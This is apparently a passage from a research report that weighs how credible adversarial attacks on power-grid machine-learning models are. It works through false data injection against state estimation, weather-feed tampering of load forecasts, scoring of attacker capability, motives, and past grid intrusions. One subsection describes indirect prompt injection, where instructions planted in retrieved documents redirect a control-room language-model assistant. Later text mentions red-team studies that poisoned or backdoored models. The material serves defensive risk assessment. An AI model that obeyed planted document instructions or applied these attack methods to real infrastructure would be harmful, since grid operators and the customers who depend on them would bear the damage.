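The bad-data check compares the actual readings, z, with those that the estimated state would produce, Hŝ. The difference, z − Hŝ, is the residual. The control centre suspects bad data if its size, ‖z − Hŝ‖, exceeds a threshold. The centre sets this threshold high enough that ordinary meter errors rarely cause an alarm.

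Now suppose that the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors that the attacker wants to see in the estimate. Then:

new estimate = K(z + Hc) = ŝ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(ŝ + c) = z − Hŝ

The estimate is wrong by exactly c, but the residual is the same as before. If the original readings passed the check, the altered ones pass too.

To see why, suppose that the only unknown is the power flowing along one line, which has two equally accurate meters, one at each end. If the line loses no power, both meters should show the same value, and the best estimate is their average.

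| Attack | Meter 1 (MW) | Meter 2 (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 99 | 100 | +1, −1 |
| 20 added to one meter | 121 | 99 | 110 | +11, −11 |
| 20 added to both meters | 121 | 119 | 120 | +1, −1 |

The check detects disagreement between meters, and an attacker who changes both readings by the same amount causes no disagreement. On a full-sized grid, the attacker can use H to find which combinations of changes have the same effect.

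Liu and colleagues tried the attack on simulated systems of up to 300 buses. The largest has 1,122 meters, and an attacker who wants to put a chosen error into one state variable usually needs to alter only 10 of them. If the attacker does not mind disturbing other parts of the estimate, 27 are enough for any single variable. Choosing the errors in ten variables at once takes between 60 and 140 meters. These figures assume that the attacker can pick the meters. If the attacker controls a random set of meters instead, and it includes fewer than a tenth of the total, they will almost never find a combination that passes the check.

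### Whether universal perturbations are as credible

Song and colleagues claim that universal perturbations and false data injection "have the same credibility". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A universal perturbation does not depend on the live voltages.
2. The vector a = Hc does not depend on live measurements either, because H is constant and c is arbitrary.
3. Both attackers therefore need only static knowledge and the ability to alter measurements.
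4. False data injection has long been a serious concern for researchers.
5. Universal perturbations deserve the same concern.

The claim about universal perturbations is correct for the voltage values, although the attacker still has to know when the fault clears. The claim that H is constant is more doubtful. Liu and colleagues point out that a grid's configuration changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only power companies' control centres know the current configuration. If the attacker uses an outdated H, the injected data no longer cancel out of the residual, and the check may detect them. It may also miss them because it has to tolerate ordinary measurement error, and Liu and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

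The universal attacker may have an advantage here. The Nanyang trajectories cover many grid layouts, and a single perturbation misled the model on many of them. An attacker who stole such a data set once might be able to use it for months.

False data injection may require an attacker to reach fewer places than a universal perturbation does. Each meter's reading depends mainly on nearby buses, so the readings that have to change in false data injection tend to lie close to the target. Ten meters might sit in a handful of neighbouring substations. A universal attacker needs about half the buses on the grid, by the Nanyang rule of thumb. Timing is also easier for false data injection. The altered meters have to change together, but state estimation runs during ordinary operation, so the attacker can choose the moment, whereas a universal perturbation has to arrive in the second after a fault.

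The two attackers also differ in how sure they can be of escaping detection. Liu and colleagues prove that their altered readings pass one check that control centres commonly use. Song and colleagues show that their perturbations mislead a particular model, but they did not run the altered voltages through any such check. A universal perturbation might pass one, but nothing in the way the attacker computes it makes that likely.

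The remaining assumption is that false data injection is itself a credible threat. Liu and colleagues are more cautious about this than many who cite them. They call their attacks practical and easy to launch if the attacker knows the configuration and can modify the meters, but conclude that real-world constraints strictly limit such attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". Many of the meters are in substations with guarded access. The linear description becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the attack's effect there, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong with the estimate. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, similarly object that most earlier attacks on power systems assume an attacker who fully knows the grid's configuration and can, for example, change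 meter data at will.

Other researchers have answered part of this objection. Liu and colleagues describe a 2010 attack by Sandberg and others that uses the more accurate, nonlinear description of power flow. It aims only to falsify one power-flow measurement without raising an alarm, and it requires less knowledge of the grid. Song and colleagues cite a later attack that needs no prior knowledge of the grid's layout. These attackers need to know less, but they still have to alter the meters, as would an attacker using universal perturbations. Bobba and others worked out a lower limit on how many meters an operator must protect to prevent the attack, so an operator may not have to protect them all.

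The comparison therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Song and colleagues draw. Universal perturbations can be prepared in advance, an important advantage they share with false data injection. But on a large grid they would probably need many more sites and much tighter timing, which makes them less credible than false data injection, whose credibility is already disputed.

### Altering the weather forecast

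Some of a grid model's data come from outside the operator's network. Zhang and colleagues mention weather forecasts and wind speeds among the inputs that grid control systems collect from external sources. Chen and colleagues used such a source to attack load forecasting, the prediction of how much electricity customers will use. Their forecasting models use past demand, the calendar and the forecast temperature. Utilities mostly get the forecast temperature from an external weather service, and the attacker changes it by a few degrees.

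Chen and colleagues trained three neural networks on hourly electricity demand in Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017, with weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. On unaltered data, the average error was between 1.5 and 1.7 per cent. They attacked the networks without using the weights, either through a substitute model trained on historical data or by querying the real model. When the attacker could alter each temperature by up to 4°F (about 2.2°C), the average error rose to between 9 and 13 per cent. A change of 1°F shifted some hourly forecasts by more than 500 megawatts, on a system where demand ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts.

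These perturbations are input-specific, which would make them hard to deliver against the stability model. With the forecasting model, however, the attacker can see the input without breaking into any system. Chen and colleagues downloaded the demand records and weather forecasts from online services, and note that an attacker could collect the same data continuously. The attacker also has much more time, because the utility prepares the demand forecast a day ahead.

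The attacker knows more than Chen and colleagues' phrase "minimal assumptions" suggests. In the main experiments, the substitute model was trained on the same data as the real one, and they acknowledge that a different data set could weaken the attack. The attacker also knows which family of neural network the utility uses. The query-based method requires an attacker who can submit inputs to the utility's model, which Chen and colleagues consider possible where a company sells forecasting as an online service.

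Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the weather data, and their experiments do not include that step. The attacker would have to compromise the weather service or its connection to the utility. The weather service may be less guarded than the utility, and one intrusion may be enough. A utility could make the attack harder by comparing the temperatures with those from a second service, which is much cheaper than installing a second set of voltage sensors.

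They also simulated what would happen if a utility scheduled its generators using the false forecasts. Over ten weeks of forecasts that the attacker had pushed down, the utility had to disconnect customers on 19 days if the attacker used a substitute model and on 22 if the attacker used queries. On most days, the scheduled generators could not keep up with rapid rises in demand. But the simulated grid has only seven generators and a reserve of 3 per cent. During the day, it can use only the generators scheduled the day before, and if they fall short, it disconnects customers. A real operator would see demand running above the forecast and could start other plants or buy power from neighbouring grids. The forecasting errors are therefore stronger evidence than the power cuts.

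Even with these limits, the attack is in some ways more credible than anything in the Nanyang study. It needs one data source instead of 20 buses, and Chen and colleagues say that utilities already widely use neural networks for the task it targets.

### Objects in front of a camera

Anyone who can put something in a camera's view can alter the camera's input. In the Tesla demonstration with road stickers, the car's camera carried the altered scene to the model, and read access was again easy to obtain. The difficult part is making a physical object that keeps working as the camera moves and the distance, angle and light change.

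Operators of other infrastructure also use cameras, for instance to look for defects in equipment. Sánchez and colleagues surveyed 34 studies and found only one on attacks against computer vision. It covered object recognition and defect detection on the grid. An attacker who wanted to hide a defect would need to get close to the equipment, and a missed defect might not cause a failure for a long time.

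### Text for a control-room assistant

A language-model assistant typically answers a question by retrieving relevant documents and passing them to the model with the question. The model receives all of this as text and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the operator's instructions from instructions written in a document. An attacker who can insert instructions into a document may therefore be able to change the answer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker can write these instructions in ordinary language, without computing any gradients. The assistant may also repeat a false fact from a document, such as the wrong limit for a transformer in a manual.

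The access an attacker needs depends on the document. A vendor's notice or an incoming email comes from outside, so an attacker may be able to supply one without breaking into the utility. To change an internal switching procedure, the attacker would first need access to the system that stores it. The planted text can remain in place for months, but the attacker does not control whether an operator asks a relevant question or whether the assistant then retrieves that document.

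Utilities have begun to adopt language-model assistants such as VoltWrite, but there is much less evidence that an attacker could use one to disrupt a grid. The unsafe switching recommendation that Thapa and colleagues describe is hypothetical, and an operator would have to accept it. The only text-based study in the survey by Sánchez and colleagues dates from 2021, before such assistants came into use. An assistant that could operate equipment itself would be a more serious target because the attacker would not need a person to make a mistake.

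### The routes compared

Weather data and documents are easier to reach than substation voltages, but the decisions that depend on them are slower. A utility has hours to question a day-ahead forecast, and an operator usually has at least a few minutes to question an assistant's advice. The stability model has to classify the grid almost at once, but its data come from guarded sites. On the road, anyone could put down something that makes a car steer, and the car may respond immediately. That is a good reason to worry more about adversarial objects in transport than about adversarial voltages on the grid.

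In the table, the figure of about 20 buses is the Nanyang rule of thumb for a 39-bus grid.

| Route | Access needed | Timing needed | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-centre network | A foothold where the readings come together | After the readings arrive and before the model classifies them | One |
| Communication links, input-specific attack | Interception and a way past the encryption | Hold readings for up to a second, then return them altered | 39 buses to read, about 20 to alter; fewer break-ins if links share equipment |
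| Communication links, universal attack | Interception and a way past the encryption | Start when the fault clears | About 20 buses; fewer break-ins if links share equipment |
| Sensors, universal attack only | Transmitting equipment within range of each sensor | Start when the fault clears, at all sites together | About 20 buses |
| Meters, false data injection | Control of the meters or their data, and the current grid configuration | Change the readings together, before the configuration changes | Often 10 of 1,122 meters for one chosen error |
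| Weather data | The weather service or its connection to the utility | Before the utility prepares its forecast | Possibly one |
| Camera's view | A place that the camera will see | Before the camera looks there | One |
| Documents for an assistant | A document that the assistant will retrieve | Before an operator asks a relevant question | One |

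## How attacker capability is rated

Song and colleagues describe an attacker who holds the master keys to a grid's communication links as strong, and they describe interfering with the grid's sensors as delicate work. An operator who can guard against only one of these threats needs a way to compare them. Security engineers use two kinds of scale for this, one that scores attacks by the effort they take and one that ranks attackers by their capabilities.

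### Scoring the attack

The usual score for effort is attack potential, from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories test the security of products such as smart cards. The evaluator describes one complete attack, rates it on five factors and adds up the points. These are the method's long-standing general-purpose values:

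| Factor | Ratings and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
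| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

A total below 10 counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and 25 or more as beyond high.

Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it only under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" if only a few people have it. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and to how many targets. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access to fewer than ten targets, "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred targets, and "difficult" if it exceeds either of those limits. "None" means the opportunity closes before the attack can finish, as when the owner changes a key every week and the attack takes two weeks. The evaluator then discards the attack, whatever its other scores.

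Working out an attack takes more effort than copying it, which may take very little once somebody has published a script. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts the scoring for the EU's certification scheme and covers devices such as tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours. For these devices, ENISA has evaluators score the identification of an attack (working it out) separately from its exploitation (copying it), then add the two scores.

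### Two attacks on the stability model

The same table can compare a universal perturbation at the sensors with an input-specific one on the links. Suppose both attackers start outside the operator's systems, face a grid like the 39-bus test system, and need to alter about 20 buses. The scores below are illustrative and based on judgement, and another assessor could rate most of them one step higher or lower.

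1. Time. Both attackers have to obtain training data, compute and test a perturbation, and prepare their route. Six months is a plausible guess for each, which gives 17 points.
2. Expertise. Both need machine learning and a second field, either electromagnetic interference or breaking into encrypted networks. That gives 8 points each.
3. Knowledge. An operator would probably limit the training data to certain teams, so it rates as sensitive, at 7 points. The attacker on the links also needs the master keys, which are critical, at 11.
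4. Window of opportunity. Both attackers must be in position when a fault happens. They may have to wait more than a month, so each scores 10.
5. Equipment. The transmitters have to be built for the job (7 points). The attacker on the links needs specialised software to gather and rewrite readings (4 points).

| Factor | Universal, at the sensors | Input-specific, on the links |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 17 |
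| Expertise | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 49 | 50 |

The entries are too rough for a one-point difference to be meaningful. The bands do not separate the attacks either, because time and expertise alone reach 25, which puts both attacks in "beyond high" before the assessor considers the grid. The scale suits products that a laboratory can buy and take apart, and its top band starts well below the difficulty of attacking this many guarded sites.

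The window of opportunity decides the comparison. If the control centre discards readings that arrive a second late, an attacker on the links doesn't have time to compute the perturbation. The window is then rated "none", which rules out the input-specific attack, while the attack at the sensors keeps its 49 points. If the model needs only 0.09 seconds of data, like the one Li and colleagues tested, the delay might go unnoticed and the input-specific attack would keep its 50 points.

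The attack at the sensors could fail in the same way if guards found the transmitters before a fault occurred. An attacker who can cause a fault does not have to wait for one, which would make the window "moderate" in both columns and take six points off each total.

Adding the points also implies that an attacker can make up for having less of one resource by having more of another. This is reasonable for time and expertise, since a less skilled attacker may just need longer. But six more months of computing will not help someone who cannot get near a substation. Only a rating of "None" treats a factor as a requirement rather than something the attacker can offset, so the separate entries are more useful than the total.

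The people who fill in the entries also disagree. *Threat analysis and adversarial model for Smart Grids* (Sande-Ríos, Canal-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Singer and others, who asked security staff at grid operators about attacks that academics had proposed. The survey found that threats that could affect the grid were less common than the academic literature suggests, partly because researchers had relied on incomplete simulations. The paper therefore bases its account of attackers on known vulnerabilities in grid equipment and on past attacks. An assessor could do the same with the scores above, for instance by looking up how long intruders have taken to get through the gateway model that the operator uses.

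### Ranking the attacker

ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, defines security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. The first columns below follow PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a guide for industrial engineers. The last column comes from OT Security Notes (2026), a set of notes on securing industrial equipment.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical attacker |
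|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in particular | None in particular | None in particular | None: casual or accidental | Someone who makes a mistake |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | Amateurs with ready-made tools, disgruntled employees |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | Hacktivists, organised crime |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High | States and persistent hacking groups |

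There is also a level 0, for systems that need no protection. According to the IEC, the international body that publishes the standards, an operator first groups its equipment into zones by risk and identifies the communication channels, or conduits, between them. It then sets a target level for each based on the threat and the risk. The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, says the level determines which components the operator should select. The levels therefore mainly guide how much protection to buy.

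Both attacks scored above would fall at level 3 or 4 because they require sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems. To choose between the levels, the assessor has to decide whether 20 transmitters count as "moderate" or "extended" resources, but the definitions give no figures.

The levels also rest on the assumption that means, resources, skills and motivation rise together. A disgruntled employee fits level 2 poorly, because someone who runs a plant's control system has more than generic skills and may be highly motivated, though short of money. PLCnext instead lists operators and maintenance staff at level 1, for carelessness, and describes level 2 as individuals and companies with generic security knowledge. An assessor who chooses a level based on a familiar type of attacker may therefore choose the wrong one.

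The levels also leave a gap when an attacker interferes with a sensor. An operator can treat the network traffic between two zones as a conduit and protect it to level 4, but a false reading from the sensor would pass through it like any other reading.

The levels include motivation, which the Common Criteria table omits. An insider at the control centre may need little effort to fool the model but have no reason to do so.

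### Real-time access and static knowledge

Song and colleagues give knowledge of the model or its training data only "marginal" weight compared with real-time access, because a patient intruder can steal static information at any time. Neither scale weighs its factors this way. The Common Criteria table, for example, assigns 11 points to critical knowledge and 10 to a difficult window of opportunity.

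Work on image recognition gives some support to the table. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) first tried to fool the commercial models of large technology companies, and found that they did not know what to train their substitute model on. They then tested what happens when an attacker guesses wrong. They set up three tasks, such as distinguishing cats from dogs, and collected one set of images for each from Google and another from Bing. They varied the source of the images, the structure of the model and the balance between the two classes, which gave eight cases, from a substitute that matches the real model in all three respects to one that matches in none.

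Alecci and colleagues ran about 13,000 tests of 14 attacks and found that each kind of mismatch made the attacks noticeably weaker. A difference in class balance could greatly reduce their effect. This matters for stability assessment because the balance there depends on how engineers built the data set, and an outsider would have to guess it.

The Nanyang substitute shares the real model's structure and training data. This puts it in the first of the eight cases, which Alecci and colleagues call ideal for the attacker and treat as equivalent to a white-box attack. The black-box results in Song and colleagues' journal version therefore show how well an attack works after the theft has succeeded. Images and voltages may behave differently, so the size of the effect in one is not a reliable guide to its size in the other. Still, the rule looks right only for an intruder already inside the operator's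 systems, because for an outsider the theft is a large part of the work.

Studies that describe the attacker by knowledge alone can obscure how much access an attack requires. Li and colleagues say that their white-box attacker represents "a fully compromised interface" and their attacker with limited knowledge represents an intrusion at the sensors or on the communication network. But someone who takes over an interface can alter the data passing through it without knowing the model's weights, and a former employee may know the weights but have no access to the data. An assessor should therefore score knowledge and access separately.

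### What one capability implies

Some comparisons need no points. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, propose a method that starts from a system's assets, such as its inputs, model and training data, and asks what an attacker could do to each. The three work at Intel. They distinguish four degrees of reading:

- inspecting an asset in full
- inspecting part of it
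- inferring something about it from outside
- monitoring when the system uses it

They also distinguish four degrees of writing: making arbitrary changes, making limited changes, influencing the asset through something it depends on, and contributing data to it without being able to read it. The ninth capability is withholding the asset altogether.

Under the rating rules, a vulnerability that gives an attacker a strong capability also gives weaker ones. For example, anyone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also make limited changes, inspect it and delete it. The rules apply only to the capabilities a vulnerability provides. For an attack, the assessor lists the minimum capabilities it needs, because weaker ones would not be enough.

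On the grid, an attacker who can mount an input-specific attack on the links can read the voltages from all 39 buses and alter about 20. With the training data, the same attacker could instead add a universal perturbation to those 20, so the universal attack never needs a stronger attacker than the input-specific one. Attacks on the links and attacks on the sensors can't be ranked this way, because one uses a stolen key to get past encryption, the other uses a transmitter beside a substation, and having one of these capabilities doesn't give an attacker the other.

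An attacker who can change only part of a model's input, such as one bus's readings, has limited capability over the input as a whole, even if they can change that part arbitrarily. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also warn that an attacker with a stronger capability than an attack needs will probably have it at a different point in the system, and will have to adapt the technique. For example, an intruder in the control centre could apply a universal perturbation too, but would do it in software, so the 7 points for transmitters would no longer apply.

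On the grid, someone who directs interference at a voltage sensor can shift its reading without knowing what the reading is. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, however, assume that whoever can make limited changes to an asset can also read part of it. This is usually true of a camera, since a person who can put an object in front of it can see the scene. Their definitions are deliberately conservative, so that a defender has to rule capabilities out instead of proving each one. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but in a judgement of credibility it would credit the sensor attacker with read access they do not have.

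### Deriving the attacker from the target

The Nanyang procedure begins with six known attacks, while *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (2021) begins with the system. Spirito, Zhang and colleagues wrote the report at Idaho National Laboratory and three universities for designers of advanced nuclear reactors that would run with few or no staff on site.

The assessors list everything an attacker might target, including algorithms, databases, software tools, suppliers and people. They then work through three phases for each target. First, they list the ways to subvert it. Second, they work out what an attacker would need for each one. Third, they identify the security controls that would stop or reveal such an attacker, and consider whether the attacker could evade them.

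In one example, a fictional reactor has a machine-learning system that diagnoses faults and recommends actions. An attacker who wants to interrupt its power supply might distort the data from the control rods so that the system shuts the reactor down for no reason. Spirito and colleagues list five abilities the attacker needs: finding vulnerabilities, turning them into a plan, obtaining the resources, getting into the system that reports on the rods, and controlling the data it sends. This list is more useful than calling the attacker "strong" because a defender can look for the step that is easiest to block.

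In a second example, the attacker targets the software environment where a supplier's engineers build the model. Spirito and colleagues estimate that this would take at least two months of funding, familiarity with companies that employ data scientists, and outside help with reactor design. An attacker who also targets the engineers would need skill in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). Spirito and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the two-month figure, which is worth 7 points on the Common Criteria scale.

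Spirito and colleagues' third example is a small reactor that powers a military base. Its monitoring sensors are on a network with no outside connection. Under the base's rules, the operators must put the reactor into a low-power safe mode if they see more than five anomalies in an hour, so an attacker could disrupt the base just by generating false alarms. Spirito and colleagues conclude that defenders should assume an attacker equivalent to a nation-state, who may be able to exploit several previously unknown vulnerabilities, because the network is isolated and the site is military. The isolation affects what the attack requires, but the military nature of the site affects only who would want to carry it out. An assessor who combines the two may overlook a less capable attacker with an easy route, such as a maintenance contractor who swaps one component for another.

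Idaho National Laboratory later had researchers try some of these attacks. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* that they gave teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University six scenarios, including poisoning a model's training data, hiding a backdoor in the model and fooling an access-control system. Each team subverted a machine-learning model, in some cases so that it misclassified disturbances in a reactor. The teams worked on test systems, so their success gives evidence about the expertise entry but almost none about access. The report also sets out a curriculum for teaching such attacks, with courses at Idaho State, so the need for expertise is a weak barrier to a patient attacker.

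### How ratings age

A score reflects the attackers and tools that existed when it was worked out, and general-purpose AI is now changing both. Thapa and colleagues conclude from their review that AI lowers attackers' costs, lets more people attempt an attack and leaves defenders less time to respond. They say attackers can use it to speed up reconnaissance, social engineering, the adaptation of known exploits and the coordination of multi-stage attacks. They also object to sorting attackers into states, criminals and hacktivists, because these labels don't capture how much AI changes what each group can do. The same objection applies to using the typical attackers in the table of security levels as a shortcut. The review is a qualitative synthesis, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

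To see which entries would change, suppose both attackers on the stability model have AI tools that can do most of the machine learning and programming. The new scores are again illustrative.

| Factor | Universal, at the sensors | Input-specific, on the links |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17, now 13 | 17, now 7 |
| Expertise | 8, now 6 | 8, now 6 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 10 |
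| Equipment | 7 | 4, now 0 |
| Total | 49, now 43 | 50, now 34 |

Both attackers now need an expert in one field instead of two. The attacker on the links no longer needs specialised tools, and saves much more time than the attacker at the sensors because nearly all of the work is software. AI may help the attacker at the sensors with design, but someone still has to build the transmitters, test them and place them near about 20 substations. The keys and training data are as closely guarded as before, so the knowledge entries stay the same. If AI makes the keys or data easier to steal, the saving is counted under time.

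The two attacks had the same rating, but the one on the links is now rated nine points easier. This contradicts Song and colleagues' ranking unless the control centre rejects late data, which AI does nothing to prevent. An attacker using a universal perturbation on the links would benefit from the same tools and would not have to wait for the full second of readings. On these assumptions, the rating of the attack on the stability model most needs revisiting.

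Researchers can test part of this by having an AI model attack a simulated network. The result mainly helps rate time and expertise, and its relevance to a grid depends on what the network contains. A test on a network of office computers can show how easily a model might reach an operator's enterprise systems. A test that informs the score for the links would need to include substation equipment, encrypted measurements and a deadline of about a second. Simulated networks can't show how hard it would be for an attacker to stand outside 20 substations unnoticed.

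In their first report, Spirito and colleagues advise assessors to re-examine attackers' abilities each time they repeat the analysis, because attackers learn from their successes and failures. In the second, they recommend that nuclear regulators set up a programme to track how well attackers can subvert machine-learning systems.

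## What attackers want and what they have done

An attacker with enough access and skill still needs a reason to fool the model. Hostility towards a grid operator is not enough, because the attack only produces a wrong output. For judging credibility, an attacker is motivated only if the effects of that error would serve their goal. Even a determined and well-funded attacker may not meet this condition, because the error may come at the wrong time, do the wrong kind of harm or depend on events outside the attacker's control.

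### What each error of a stability model delivers

An attack that makes the model miss a coming collapse keeps the operator from taking restorative action. Because the attack does not cause the fault itself, it does harm only if a fault occurs while the attack is running, the fault is severe enough to bring down the grid, the operator's action would have saved the grid, and no other protection does the same job.

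An attacker who wants a false alarm needs only an ordinary fault, because the aim is to make the model misjudge a grid that is recovering. Suppose, for illustration, that a grid has 50 transmission faults a year and that one in a hundred would end in collapse if nobody acted. The attacker then has an opportunity to cause a false alarm about once a week, but waits two years on average for an opportunity to make the model miss a collapse. If the attacker can stay in position for one year, the chance that a dangerous fault occurs is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. If the perturbation works only half the time, the chance of causing a missed collapse that year falls to 22 per cent.

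The Nanyang simulations cannot provide the real figures because Song and colleagues made every fault a short circuit on all three phases, which is the rarest kind on real lines and usually the most severe.

If the attacker can cause a fault, the missed collapse turns a disturbance that the operator could have contained into a wider blackout. This is the most coherent motive for hiding a collapse, but it assumes the attacker can already damage the grid.

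False alarms do less harm than missed collapses, but they are easier to hide. A blackout after a missed collapse would bring in investigators at once, whereas if the operator disconnects customers after a false alarm and the voltage then recovers, the alarm looks correct. Engineers would have to simulate the fault again, or compare the model's input with recordings kept at the substations, to discover that the grid would have recovered anyway.

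The two errors therefore suit different attackers. Song and colleagues do not report them separately, so their accuracy figures cannot show who would benefit from the attacks.

### Which goals the errors would serve

Sande-Ríos and colleagues list five motives for attacking a grid: geopolitics, damage to the energy sector, harm to its users, money and fame. They assign these to six kinds of attacker, from state-sponsored groups to customers who want a smaller bill. They don't list activists separately. Activists share some of the ideology the researchers attribute to terrorists and some of the desire for recognition they attribute to amateurs. The table below matches goals like these to model errors.

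| Attacker and goal | Error that would serve it | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| State: an outage at a chosen moment | Missed collapse | A dangerous fault at that moment |
| State: concealment of an intrusion | Missed anomaly | A model that looks for intrusions |
| Criminal: extortion | Repeated false alarms | A way to prove responsibility, and a victim who cannot switch the model off |
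| Criminal: market gain | A demand forecast that is wrong in a known direction | A trading position that profits from it |
| Insider: sabotage | Either stability error | A way to avoid suspicion |
| Activist: publicity | A visible failure, such as a false alarm that cuts off customers | Public recognition that the activist caused it |
| Customer: a smaller bill | A failure to flag false meter readings | Access to their own meter |

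A state that wants an outage to look like an accident has reason to fool a model, because investigators may blame the model. But Sande-Ríos and colleagues also describe attacks on the grid as a means of coercion. Coercion works only if the victim at least suspects who is responsible, so a state that wants to coerce gains little from an error that looks like a software fault.

Adversarial attacks are poorly suited to extortion, because a criminal has to show control over something the victim needs and then offer to give it back. An operator who receives a threat about the stability model can stop using it and fall back on older methods, whereas a company doesn't have that option when a criminal encrypts its files.

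Activists have a similar difficulty, since the public sees a power cut and an embarrassed operator but not the activists' cause. An object that makes a car's camera system fail in front of an audience would suit them better.

Market gain is the best match in the table. The load-forecasting attack by Chen and colleagues could push forecasts down. A utility that expects too little demand buys too little electricity the day before and has to buy the rest at short notice, usually at a higher price. A trader with electricity to sell at short notice would profit. If the trader sold 100 megawatts for one hour and the attack raised the price by €20 per megawatt-hour, the gain would be €2,000, and the trader could repeat it on any ordinary day without waiting for a fault. The main deterrent is that trades leave records, and a regulator may notice someone who profits whenever the forecast is wrong.

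Sande-Ríos and colleagues list market manipulation among criminals' goals, but the only attacks they attribute to criminals are sending malicious commands and disrupting service. They attribute false data injection only to states, terrorists, insiders and fraudulent customers. An assessor who followed this classification strictly would overlook a criminal who injected false data by altering a weather feed.

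Some model errors are of very little use to an attacker or anyone else. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a smart heating system called Squid with 18 people in 10 British households over seven weeks in early 2023. Squid learns what temperature people want at each energy price. The researchers simulated attacks by adding false training data and by altering the prices that the model received. Before any training, Squid's target is 22 degrees when energy is free and falls by 0.245 degrees for each unit of price. If an attacker makes the price look 10 units lower, the target temperature in someone else's home rises by about 2.5 degrees.

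Sending a false price to one home's heating system is hardly worth the effort of breaking in. But the same false price can be useful to a state if it reaches a hundred thousand homes across a region, because their heating would respond together. Sande-Ríos and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls enough devices of this kind could upset the balance between supply and demand.

### How attackers have struck infrastructure

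In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had entered the office networks through malicious email attachments, which Sande-Ríos and colleagues describe as a common start to complex attacks on grids. They then stole the passwords that staff used to connect remotely, took over the operators' workstations and opened the circuit breakers. They also overwrote the software in devices that passed commands to the substations, so engineers had to travel to the substations and restore power by hand.

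A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour with malware now known as Industroyer. It used the same protocols as grid equipment, so breakers at a transmission substation responded to its commands as if they came from the control centre. The malware also included a tool meant to disable protective relays.

In 2017, the attackers behind Triton targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the plant down if conditions become dangerous. The attackers tried to reprogram them, but something went wrong and the controllers shut the plant down. The shutdown led investigators to the intrusion.

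On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. According to CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, they damaged controller software and deleted files. The farms lost contact with the grid operator, but electricity generation and heat supply continued.

None of these attacks is known to have involved fooling a learned model. The attackers sent commands to equipment, rewrote its software or destroyed it. Attackers have also falsified data, as when Stuxnet replayed old sensor readings, but they did so to deceive operators and conventional alarms.

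These cases are still evidence about motive. A safety controller matters only when something else goes wrong, and so does a stability model that should detect a collapse. The Triton attackers put great effort into attacking a safeguard whose failure alone would have done nothing on a normal day. Nobody has established whether they also planned to cause an accident. The relay tool in Kyiv likewise suggests an interest in removing protection before or after a disturbance. Missed-collapse attacks therefore shouldn't be dismissed on the assumption that no attacker would bother with a safeguard. The cases don't provide similar evidence that attackers would want to cause false alarms, because those who wanted to disconnect customers opened the breakers themselves.

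### Attacks on models in other industries

Phishing and spam detectors are better places to look for attacks on models, because companies have used machine learning in them for years and criminals try to get past them every day. At a research seminar in July 2022, several attendees from industry said of these criminals that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to check this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

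For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, which the company's experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that security specialists had known for decades. The paper's website includes screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

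This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but the sample could have missed more sophisticated attacks because it contains only pages near the boundary between "phishing" and "legitimate". An attacker who used gradients and aimed for a safe margin, as κ allows in the Carlini–Wagner method, would have made the detector misclassify the page with high confidence, and the page would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

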